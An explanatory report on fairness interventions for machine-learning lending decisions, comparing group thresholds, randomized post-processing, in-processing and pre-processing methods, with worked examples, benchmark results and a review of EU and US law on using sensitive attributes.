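Under the rule for equalized odds, the lender refuses about 97 of A's 318 high scorers at random. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes the general method, which computes four probabilities of reversing a decision, one for each combination of group and prediction, and then uses them to choose at random which decisions to reverse. As with a random mixture of models, two identical applicants can get different decisions, and the lender can't give the refused one a reason that doesn't apply equally to the accepted one.

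A random draw can also make an audit hard to repeat. Narla got different results from identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, the group-threshold method in the toolkit Fairlearn, despite fixing the random seed for the models. ThresholdOptimizer makes its own random draw when it produces decisions, and that draw has a separate seed. Fixing both seeds made the results repeatable.

A lottery gives everyone in it the same chance, so it is easier to defend when the score can't distinguish between them. The defence is weak if the lender has thrown away more detailed information, for example by rounding its scores to "high" and "low".

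Using only fixed thresholds avoids the lottery. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) present *OxonFair*, a toolkit that searches for the best fixed threshold for each group. They acknowledge that a method with randomized thresholds outperforms any method limited to one fixed threshold per group. The difference is extreme in the lending example, where fixed thresholds can satisfy equal opportunity only by accepting everyone or nobody. It should usually be small when scores are fine-grained. The search is fast for a few groups, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult records, it took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

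The same toolkit offers a way to manage without new applicants' group labels. A second model estimates each applicant's group, and the lender sets a threshold for each *estimated* group, choosing the thresholds so that the *true* groups in its past data meet the criterion. In a neural network, the lender can build this adjustment into the model. If the last layer computes the loan score as $w^\top h$ from internal numbers $h$, and another set of weights $v$ estimates membership of B, then lowering the threshold for B by $t$ amounts to

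$$w^\top h + t\,v^\top h = (w + t\,v)^\top h$$

apart from constants. The lender only has to change the last weights from $w$ to $w + tv$. This makes the method intra-processing, and the resulting network needs no group label as an input.

### When equality makes a group worse off

In the lending example, equal opportunity leaves B with the same 88 loans as before, while 90 people in A who would have repaid lose theirs. Critics call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off. Equalized odds has almost the same effect, since 82 repayers in A lose their loans and about three in B gain one. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) proves that such results extend beyond one dataset. When a method optimizes for fairness, the best solution is often to introduce errors deliberately in one group.

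This weakens one of Hardt and colleagues' arguments for their criteria, that equal opportunity shifts the burden of uncertainty from a poorly predicted group to the lender, which can respond by investing in better predictions. In the example, creditworthy people in A bear much of that burden. Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores also found that equalized odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

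They have a stronger argument about incentives. Suppose the lender had the finer score described earlier, which identifies 62 of B's low scorers, 25 of whom would repay. The most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity would then raise B's true positive rate from 50% to 71% and lower A's by only 4 percentage points, with an accuracy of 75.0%. Better predictions for B would replace most of the levelling down with levelling up. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

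Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticized levelling down in 2023. As *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) recounts, they observed that methods for enforcing fairness often increase harm to some groups while reducing it for others. They argued that researchers rarely make the measurements needed to justify this. Their criticism draws on an older objection in political philosophy, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to Derek Parfit. The objection is that less inequality is no improvement if it comes only from reducing what the better-off have.

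Someone who values equal treatment in itself could reply that the lender wrongs B's repayers by giving them worse odds than A's, and that equalizing the odds ends this wrong even if nobody gains. That reply may persuade some people about courts or voting, but it is harder to accept about loans, because refusing the 90 repayers leaves them worse off without helping B's repayers.

Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. Meta adjusts how it delivers some advertisements under a legal settlement on discrimination. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the company could meet the settlement's targets by showing fewer people advertisements for opportunities. In the paper's experiments with real advertisements, the system reduced the targeted disparity but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

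### Minimum rates and their limits

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell proposed *minimum-rate constraints*, which require an acceptable rate for every group instead of equal rates. Delaney and colleagues include them in their toolkit. If the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 60% in each group, the most accurate solution leaves decisions for A unchanged and accepts a fifth of B's low scorers. Accuracy is 73.6%, and 12 more repayers in B get loans. This requirement is less wasteful than equal opportunity but also weaker, because a 15-point gap in true positive rates remains.

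*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that "levelling up" doesn't specify which measure should exceed the minimum. A lender could apply the floor to true positive rates, acceptance rates or something else. The paper adds that enforcing a minimum can also level down. In the lending example, a floor of 50% permits the rule that takes 90 loans from A's repayers, because that rule lowers A's rate from 75% to 50%, which still meets the floor. A floor prevents levelling down only if it is high enough for each group.

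*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* therefore combines equality with a separate floor for each group, set at the level the group would have without a fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down. The lender would have to raise B's true positive rate to 75%, with an accuracy of 67.8%. But of the 244 people in B who would then get loans, 154 would default. A loan that the borrower can't repay may harm the borrower as well as the lender, so levelling up with a poor score does not clearly benefit B.

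If the lender has money for exactly 406 loans, the number it makes now, each additional loan in B means one fewer in A, and the lender cannot meet both the separate floors and equality. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes this unavoidable loss to one group from the levelling down that a method adds by changing the total number of acceptances. With the total fixed at 406, equal opportunity puts both true positive rates at 60%, with 255 loans in A and 151 in B. Accuracy is 69.1% instead of 70.0%, but about 49 more repayers get loans than under the levelled-down rule, which would leave money for 106 loans unused. A lender that wants equal opportunity can therefore avoid much of the levelling down by fixing the number of loans in advance.

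### Thresholds that fail on new applicants

Thresholds, like constraints enforced in training, can work less well on new applicants than on past records, especially if the lender chooses the thresholds using the records that trained the model. A flexible model may memorize those records and classify them all correctly. The true positive rate on those records is then 100% in each group, which leaves no gap to correct.

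Delaney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three models that fit their training data perfectly. They compared their thresholds, chosen on held-out records, with Fairlearn's version of the reductions approach, which enforces fairness on the training data. The table shows the difference in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Model and data | Reductions, training data | Reductions, test data | Held-out thresholds, test data |
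|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 0 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, Adult | 0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Gradient boosting, heart-attack records | 0 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

Accuracy on test data was the same for both methods on Adult, and 2 points lower with held-out thresholds on the heart-attack records.

Narla's study, published in September 2026, applied ThresholdOptimizer to eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education, with two or three models in each. The initial parity gap was above 20 points in 14 combinations of model and dataset, and the method narrowed it in nine of them. The gap was below 5 points in four combinations, and the method widened it in three. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law-school data, so the results are not all independent. If those data are counted once, the method narrowed the large gaps in six of 11 or seven of 12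 combinations, depending on which evaluation is dropped.

The five failures among the large gaps came from problems with measurement or set-up. Narla defined the gap as the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test data contain only one Native American defendant, so that group's rate can only be zero or 100%. Narla therefore recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records. The random forest for the student data classified every training record correctly, so Narla chose its new thresholds on held-out records. Each entry in the table gives the parity gap before and after the adjustment, in percentage points.

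| Case | As first measured | After the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 | Groups of at least 30 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Groups of at least 30 |
| US census, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Groups of at least 30 |
| US census, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Groups of at least 30 |
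| Students, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Held-out thresholds |

The method therefore looks more reliable for large gaps than the headline count suggests. But leaving out small groups only makes the measurement steadier, and doesn't show how the method treats their members. Held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, in all four cases that Narla checked, perhaps because fewer records were left for training.

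The evidence that the method harms nearly fair models is weak. Three gaps widened, but all stayed well below the common 10-point limit. One went from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two, both from one set of agricultural loans grouped by type of business, rose from 0.5 to 1.6 points and from 0.9 to 3.1. Still, a lender with a small gap has little to gain from the adjustment and should measure the result before adopting it.

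A small remaining gap isn't enough to show that the adjustment worked well, either. In data from the lending platform Lending Club, a gradient boosting model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quartile as for those in the highest. The adjustment reduced the ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, twice the actual default rate. If the lender refused all of them, borrowers at every income level would be worse off. The parity constraint may not be the main cause, because Narla also set the method to maximize balanced accuracy, while the original model used an ordinary 50% threshold. Separating the two effects would require a model adjusted for balanced accuracy alone, which the study did not include.

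## What direct comparisons of the three stages show

A lender that controls its data, training code and thresholds could intervene at any stage. Most benchmarks don't help it choose, because they cover only one stage. The benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues covers pre-processing, and the one by Han and colleagues covers in-processing. Direct comparisons of the stages mostly favour post-processing, provided that the underlying model is accurate and the lender may use each applicant's group membership. The traditional view, as Ferrara (2026) gives it, is that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off. Theorists had given reasons to expect either result.

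### Why the theorems disagree

Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing can be as accurate as any other way of satisfying equalized odds if it starts from the ideal score, which is each applicant's true probability of repaying given their group and all their recorded features. A lender needs only an applicant's ideal score and group to imitate any rule that satisfies equalized odds. The lender picks a random person with the same score and group, and gives the applicant the decision that the rule would give that person. Among people with the same score and group, the other features don't help to predict who will repay, so the imitation makes as many errors as the original rule, on average, and has the same true and false positive rates. The same argument works for any criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including demographic parity.

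Real scores are not ideal. Hardt and colleagues measure how far a score is from the ideal one by comparing the shares of people above each threshold, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. If the largest difference is $d$, post-processing can achieve

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{lowest error rate possible under equalized odds} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d$$

With a difference of 3 percentage points, the lender could lose up to 8.5 points of accuracy, so the guarantee is weak unless the score is very good. The lender also can't calculate $d$, because it doesn't know the ideal score.

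*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which post-processing does no better than chance. For example, in lending, suppose that half of all applicants repay, and that 90% of repayers belong to group A and 90% of defaulters to group B. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a steady job. A model trained to make the fewest errors ignores jobs, accepts everyone in A and refuses everyone in B, and is right 90% of the time. A post-processor that receives only these decisions and each applicant's group cannot tell repayers from defaulters within a group. To satisfy equalized odds, it must therefore give everyone the same chance of acceptance, which reduces accuracy to 50%. Accepting only people with a steady job would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be right 80% of the time.

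This failure depends on the model's output being a bare yes or no. The true probabilities of repayment still contain the information about jobs:

| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97% | 69% |
| Group B | 31% | 3% |

With thresholds of 80% for A and 20% for B, the lender accepts exactly the people with a steady job. A model that outputs probabilities therefore solves the problem, as Hardt and colleagues' theorem implies.

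Another example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that post-processing can fail even when the model produces probability scores. Suppose the lender restricts its model to one feature, perhaps because it has few records. Training selects group membership, which predicts repayment slightly better than having a job does. Everyone in group A then gets a score of 90% and everyone in group B gets 10%, so no choice of thresholds can separate people with jobs from people without them in the same group. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a lender must consider fairness during training.

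*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) cites a later result by Globus-Harris and colleagues that narrows the disagreement. Post-processing matches in-processing if the original score is *multicalibrated*. Roughly, this means the score is right on average within every subgroup that the candidate models could pick out. The one-feature score is not multicalibrated, because it gives 90% to everyone in A, when the true figure is 97% for those with a steady job and 69% for the rest.

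*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) seems to contradict Hardt and colleagues. It proves that under mild conditions, some pre-processor is both more accurate and fairer than the most accurate post-processor. The pre-processor takes an applicant's features and group as input and can replace the applicant's record before passing it to a fixed model. If the model always accepts one record and always refuses another, the pre-processor can obtain any decision by submitting one or the other, so it can imitate every post-processor. It can also correct the model's mistakes, because its designer knows how features, groups and outcomes are related in the population.

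In effect, this pre-processor makes the predictions itself. The post-processor in the comparison receives only the model's yes-or-no prediction and the group, so the theorem mainly shows that having more information helps. Unlike in ordinary pre-processing, nobody retrains the model on the changed data. Hort and colleagues would call the method input correction, which they count as post-processing.

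| | What the post-processor receives | What it competes with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | The ideal score and the group | Any fair rule | Post-processing loses nothing |
| Woodworth and colleagues | Yes or no, or a restricted model's score, and the group | The best fair model of the permitted kind | Post-processing can fall to chance |
| Khodadadian and colleagues | Yes or no, and the group | Changes to a fixed model's inputs, using all features and the true distribution | Pre-processing wins |

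These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. The theorem that applies to a real lender depends on how close the lender's scores are to ideal, and only experiments can show how close they are.

### Unprocessing, and the two errors it addresses

Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models to compare the methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Both had a stake in the result, because Hardt co-invented the post-processing method and Cruz had led the work on FairGBM, one of its competitors.

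Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had treated post-processing unfairly in two ways. One was to require exact equality from post-processing while letting other methods leave part of the gap between groups. In the lending example, exact equalized odds reduces accuracy from 77.4% to 69.8%. An in-processing method that reached 73% but left a 10-point difference in true positive rates would look better, but post-processing can match it if allowed the same difference. The lender refuses a fifth of A's high scorers, which lowers A's true positive rate to 60%, against 50% in B, and gives an accuracy of 73.0%. Popular software lacked this relaxed version, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted difference.

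The other error was to compare methods built on different models. If a fairness method uses gradient boosting and the post-processing method it is compared with uses logistic regression, the first may outperform the second simply because boosting predicts better.

*Unprocessing* makes it possible to compare models trained under different fairness constraints. It takes a trained model, fair or not, and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose a model trained for fairness has learned to add 15 points to the score of everyone in group B. Unprocessing raises B's threshold by 15 points, which cancels the bonus. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are.

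Unprocessing should barely change an ordinary model. Training without constraints tends to produce scores that are accurate probabilities within each group, and the most profitable threshold is then the same for everyone:

$$\frac{\text{cost of a bad loan}}{\text{cost of a bad loan} + \text{cost of refusing a good one}}$$

A lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay would set the cutoff at an 82% chance of repayment in every group. Cruz and Hardt confirmed in experiments that using such a shared cutoff hardly changed the results of ordinary models.

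For each dataset, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20%, and select the most accurate, without regard to fairness.
3. On the same 20%, find the best group thresholds for that one model at each permitted difference, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

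### What the 11,000 models showed

Cruz and Hardt trained models with four ordinary learning methods: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They used each one alone and with every compatible fairness method from a list of five. Two of the five were pre-processing methods (learned fair representations and the correlation remover), and three were in-processing methods (exponentiated gradient, grid search and FairGBM). They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 random choices of settings.

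Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a 2018 US census survey: income, commuting time, health coverage, moving house and employment. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. They ran each one with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, then added a medical survey of 49,075 records, making 11 scenarios in total. They measured unfairness as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

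The most accurate model, post-processed with group thresholds, matched or beat every other model at every level of unfairness in all 11 scenarios. Where another model did better, its advantage lay within the 95% confidence interval.

Among the other methods, the exponentiated gradient method and FairGBM did best, each leading on some datasets, and the two pre-processing methods did poorly. Learned fair representations could make unfairness small, but only with a large loss of accuracy, and no model that used them came close to the best trade-offs. Post-processing also took less computing time. The exponentiated gradient method and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary boosting, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model's scores were available.

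The most accurate model was sometimes one trained with a fairness intervention. With four groups, it was plain gradient boosting for income and health coverage, boosting with the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and boosting with grid search for moving house. In three of the five tasks, the best procedure therefore combined group thresholds with an earlier intervention. This is weak evidence that the earlier intervention helped. The best of 1,000 models may have come first partly by chance, and the paper's charts show different best models for employment, which may be an error or reflect a near tie. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may gain accuracy simply by using more computing power.

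The 11 scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because ten use the same census survey. In two of the census scenarios with only two racial groups, the most accurate model's error rates already differed by less than 1 point between the groups, so there was almost nothing to correct. The medical survey gave wide confidence intervals, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that models trained on smaller datasets may produce scores further from ideal. Even that survey has 49 times as many records as the lender in the example. A lender with 1,000 records might well have to restrict its model, as in Woodworth and colleagues' second example, so the result may not apply to it.

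The choice of datasets is still a strength. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement errors in it and features that leak the label. They left out the German credit data because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973–75 and doesn't let researchers accurately determine each person's sex. Many comparisons of fairness methods rely on one or both.

### When the group is unknown or the score has other uses

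The study covers only tabular data, equalized odds, and lending decisions where the lender knows the applicant's group. Later work has tested some of these limits.

Xian and Zhao extend post-processing to applicants whose group is unknown. For demographic parity, their method amounts to giving each applicant a personal threshold, the average of the groups' thresholds weighted by the applicant's estimated chance of belonging to each group:

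$$P(\text{repays} \mid x) > \sum_g P(g \mid x)\, t_g$$

If the thresholds are 60% for A and 30% for B, an applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to A needs a repayment probability above 52.5%. The fitted thresholds generally differ from those used when groups are known. With ideal estimates of the repayment and group probabilities, the method gives the most accurate fair rule possible for a lender that knows only the features. Otherwise, the fairness of its decisions depends on how well calibrated the group estimates are.

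In Xian and Zhao's experiments, the method did better than existing in-processing and post-processing methods when the permitted unfairness was small. Xian and Zhao also show that errors in the repayment score do more damage under strict fairness limits, which helps explain why accuracy often drops sharply as the permitted gap approaches zero.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) offers limited support for a different criterion, based on the groups' acceptance rates. The best trade-offs available from decision rules were clearly better than those found by PF-SMG, an in-processing method that searches for many trade-offs in one run. At one of the points examined, the best rule was the same for both groups, so knowledge of the group couldn't explain the difference. The paper attributes the difference to limitations of PF-SMG, so the result is evidence against that method rather than against in-processing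 in general.

Comparing methods by their yes-or-no decisions can miss group differences in the underlying scores. In Xu's experiments on celebrity photographs and occupation prediction, several in-processing methods looked competitive once their scores were converted to decisions, but the scores still depended on the group, even among people with the same true outcome. Xu did not test group thresholds, but they have the same weakness by design because they leave the score unchanged. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates or credit limits, equalizing acceptance decisions does not remove group differences in those rates and limits.

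Narla found that group thresholds can also fail in practice when some groups are tiny or the model has memorized its training records. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems because their groups were large and they chose thresholds on records not used for training.

### A comparison on privacy-protected data

To protect people's privacy, some organisations release artificial records instead of real ones. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested fairness methods on models trained on such data. They used *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's record can affect the result. With a privacy setting of $\varepsilon$, changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. They tried 12 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05, where this factor is about 1.05, to 20, where it is nearly 500 million and the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

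Their main method for generating the data, AIM, counts how often combinations of values occur in selected small sets of columns, adds random noise to the counts, and draws artificial records that fit them. The experiments covered four datasets, three types of model and 20 random seeds. To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined usefulness and unfairness in one score, for which lower is better:

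$$S = \sqrt{0.5\,(1-U)^2 + 0.5\,m^2}$$

Here $U$ is either accuracy or F1, which combines the share of accepted people who repay with the share of repayers who are accepted. The gap $m$ is the difference between groups in either acceptance rates or true positive rates. With accuracy and acceptance rates, the lender's original model scores 0.271. Full demographic parity scores 0.214 with 69.8% accuracy, and a 10-point gap scores 0.209 with 72.2% accuracy, so leaving some of the gap gives a slightly better score than removing all of it.

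For each setting, Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared the best method from each stage. They chose the pre-processing method from reweighing, the disparate impact remover and learned fair representations; the in-processing method from the exponentiated gradient method and grid search; and the post-processing method from reject-option classification and the equalized-odds method.

| Comparison | Share won by post-processing | Average difference in score |
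|---|---|---|
| Against pre-processing | 72.8% | 0.020 |
| Against in-processing | 79.2% | 0.029 |

The average margin over pre-processing is small. If both methods had closed the gap completely, a difference of 0.020 would correspond to 2.8 points of accuracy. Pre-processing also did better in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

Each row summarizes 11,088 comparisons, but these come from only about 2,800 combinations of dataset, model, seed and privacy setting. Each combination counts four times, once for each pairing of the two measures of usefulness with the two gaps. The comparisons are therefore far from independent, and the paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty. Choosing the best method in each stage by its test results also assumes knowledge a lender wouldn't have in advance. This choice probably didn't favour post-processing, since pre-processing had three methods to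 choose from and post-processing had two. Angelozzi and Arcolezi excluded a third post-processing method, which aims to keep scores calibrated, because its results were erratic. Including it could only have improved the best post-processing score.

The equal weights in the formula matter more. On the Adult data, a model that predicts "no" for everyone would score 0.17 when the formula uses accuracy, close to the 0.15 of Kamiran and Calders' ordinary decision tree. It would score a much worse 0.71 with F1, so the half of the comparisons that use F1 avoid rewarding useless models.

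Post-processing may have had an advantage because it used real records to set its adjustments, while the other methods had only artificial ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the experiments with privacy-protected records for this step and reached the same conclusion. They also tuned the in-processing methods, which didn't change the ranking of the stages. They suggest that post-processing does well because it adjusts the model's decisions directly, whereas the earlier stages have to learn a correction from distorted data.

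Cruz and Hardt found that in-processing clearly outperformed pre-processing, but here pre-processing came closer to post-processing than in-processing did. One likely reason is reweighing, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test. It was the most dependable pre-processing method here, particularly for acceptance rates, which their criterion doesn't measure.

Learned fair representations did badly in both studies. On the artificial data, they often brought the gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. Their results also varied so much between random seeds that a single run could be very misleading, and the paper leaves their confidence intervals out of some charts for this reason. On COMPAS, the recoded data sometimes contained only one outcome, so a model had nothing to learn.

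The results also depended on the fairness measure. Adding fairness methods to models trained on the artificial data reduced the difference between groups in true positive rates by 12 points on average and the acceptance gap by 9 points, but increased the difference in accuracy by 2 points. When an alternative to AIM generated the data, accuracy stayed well below what the same fairness methods achieved on real data, even when the privacy protection was weak.

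### Combining stages

Woodworth and colleagues give a theoretical reason to combine in-processing with post-processing. In their procedure, the lender splits the records in half, trains a model on one half under a loose fairness limit, and uses the other half to correct the remaining differences by randomizing some decisions. They proved that this procedure is close to the best possible for a given number of records, whereas enforcing the limit only during training is not.

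The limit in training has to be loose because exact equality may be impossible in a sample. If one group has two repayers and the other has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. A rule without randomness can equalize these rates only by accepting all the repayers or none. Woodworth and colleagues proved that finding the best model under such limits is computationally intractable in general, so they propose an easier criterion for linear models.

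Dozens of publications combine stages, but there is little experimental evidence that this helps. A direct test would compare the combination with each of its parts, using the same model and the same permitted gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt's data come close to such a test. In their data, pre-processing and in-processing made no clear difference once the lender could choose a separate threshold for each group.

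### Fair PCA against group thresholds

Neither Cruz and Hardt nor Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested fair PCA. The most similar method they tested is the correlation remover, which requires each applicant's group as input. Shi and colleagues compared their projection with in-processing methods, but these were weak baselines.

If the lender has the ideal score and may use the applicant's group, then by Hardt and colleagues' theorem no other rule can be more accurate than the best group thresholds while meeting the same fairness criterion. This includes rules trained on fair PCA's features.

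The earlier fair PCA example shows how large the difference can be. Group A's average was 3 units higher on feature 1 and 4 units higher on feature 2, and fair PCA kept $z = 0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$. Suppose that the applicants who repay are those above their own group's average on feature 1, so that half of each group repays. Thresholds on feature 1 that are 3 units higher for A than for B make no errors and give both groups the same acceptance rate. Fair PCA also gives equal acceptance rates, but within each group, $z$ has a correlation of only 0.8 with feature 1. The best rule based on $z$ is right for

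$$1 - \frac{\arccos(0.8)}{\pi} = 79.5\%$$

of applicants. If repayment depended in the same way on $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, fair PCA would do no better than chance, while group thresholds would still make no errors.

This example favours thresholds because repayment depends on an applicant's position within their own group. The thresholds also use the group label, which fair PCA doesn't need. Removing the label would change little, because the original features identify the group correctly for 99.4% of applicants. A lender could estimate each applicant's group and apply that group's threshold. Its decisions would be correct at least 99.4% of the time, with an acceptance gap of at most about one percentage point. Fair PCA loses more accuracy because it discards the direction that reveals the group, but a lender with a reason not to infer anyone's group may want that direction removed.

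Real scores are not ideal, so fair PCA could still do better in an experiment, especially when there are few records, because using fewer features can reduce overfitting. A sound comparison would train the same type of model on the original and the projected features, allow both models the same acceptance gap, and report results with and without the group label at decision time.

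## Choosing an intervention and checking that it worked

Group-specific thresholds usually lose the least accuracy, but many organisations cannot use them. They may not know which group each person belongs to, or the law may forbid them to act on that knowledge. Settling both points before comparing techniques saves effort.

### The steps in order

1. Name the harm and choose a criterion that measures it. A lender worried about refusing people who would have repaid needs equal opportunity. If it distrusts its repayment records, demographic parity is safer.
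2. Measure the baseline with its uncertainty. The 95% interval for the lender's 31-point acceptance gap runs from about 25 to 37 points.
3. List what the organisation can change (data, training code, weights or only decisions) and when it knows people's groups.
4. Establish what the law allows. Collecting the sensitive attribute and using it in decisions are separate questions.
5. Choose the stage that fits the answers so far.
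6. Set the strength of the intervention on validation data, which are records not used for training. Fix the target gap beforehand.
7. Test the result on records that played no part in any earlier step. Compare it with the unmodified model and with a model that gives everyone the same answer.
8. Monitor the decisions after release.

Small organisations will struggle with the final test. If the lender sets aside 200 of its 1,000 records, only about 24 of them will be repayers from B. The margin of error for the difference in true positive rates is then about 22 points either way, so the test could barely distinguish the original 25-point difference from none. Cross-validation makes better use of the records. The lender divides them into five parts and runs the whole procedure, including the choice of strength, five times, testing on a different part each time. The margin falls to about 10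 points, although the result describes the procedure rather than the one model the lender uses in the end.

### Using sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. The EU's AI Act originally contained an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers (developers) of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a.

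Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and the providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, a standard that negotiators reinstated, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An organisation must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
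- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

The newly covered organisations may use the exception only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but its start has been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

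The deletion rule is easier to follow with methods that need ethnicity only during training. A lender can compute training weights or a fair projection and then delete the ethnicity records. Group thresholds require every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender uses them, and it is doubtful that Article 4a covers such routine use. Even if it does, it only permits the lender to process the data. European and national discrimination law determines whether the lender may apply different thresholds to two groups.

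### Treating groups differently in the United States

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment* (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from *disparate impact* (harming a group through a neutral policy without sufficient justification). Fairness interventions can reduce disparate impact while risking disparate treatment.

For lending, the main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, as the "effects test", since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, reverses this. The agency argues that the statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and, unlike the housing and employment statutes, has no wording about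 the effects of a policy. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

Opponents reply that committee reports from 1975 and 1976 show Congress meant to include disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer advocacy centre, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The judicial record is thinner than that suggests. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two others had assumed without deciding that they were possible. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading.

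The rule also leaves other laws in place, so mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and all lenders can be liable under some state laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The federal change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit.

In employment, the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order of April 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but it cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

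| Decision | Different thresholds by race or sex | Liability for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | Barred | Not under the federal credit statute, according to the CFPB; possible under state law |
| Home loan | Barred | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Hiring test | Barred | Yes, under Title VII |

### Why thresholds are more exposed

Group thresholds make different treatment part of the decision rule. The lender's parity thresholds were 70.5% for group A and 19.2% for group B, so an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying would be refused in A and accepted in B. A plaintiff can demonstrate this by changing only the group on that application. Regulation B's official commentary allows a statistical credit score to use age, provided that age does not count against elderly applicants, but does not allow it to use any other protected characteristic.

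A model that used the group only in training passes this test, because identical applications get identical decisions. That makes it easier to defend, but it could be unlawful anyway. The CFPB's new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A model trained for parity may learn to favour postcodes where members of B live, and the word "advantaging" seems to cover that. On this reading, a developer who changes a model because of its racial results has already acted on race, whatever inputs the final model takes.

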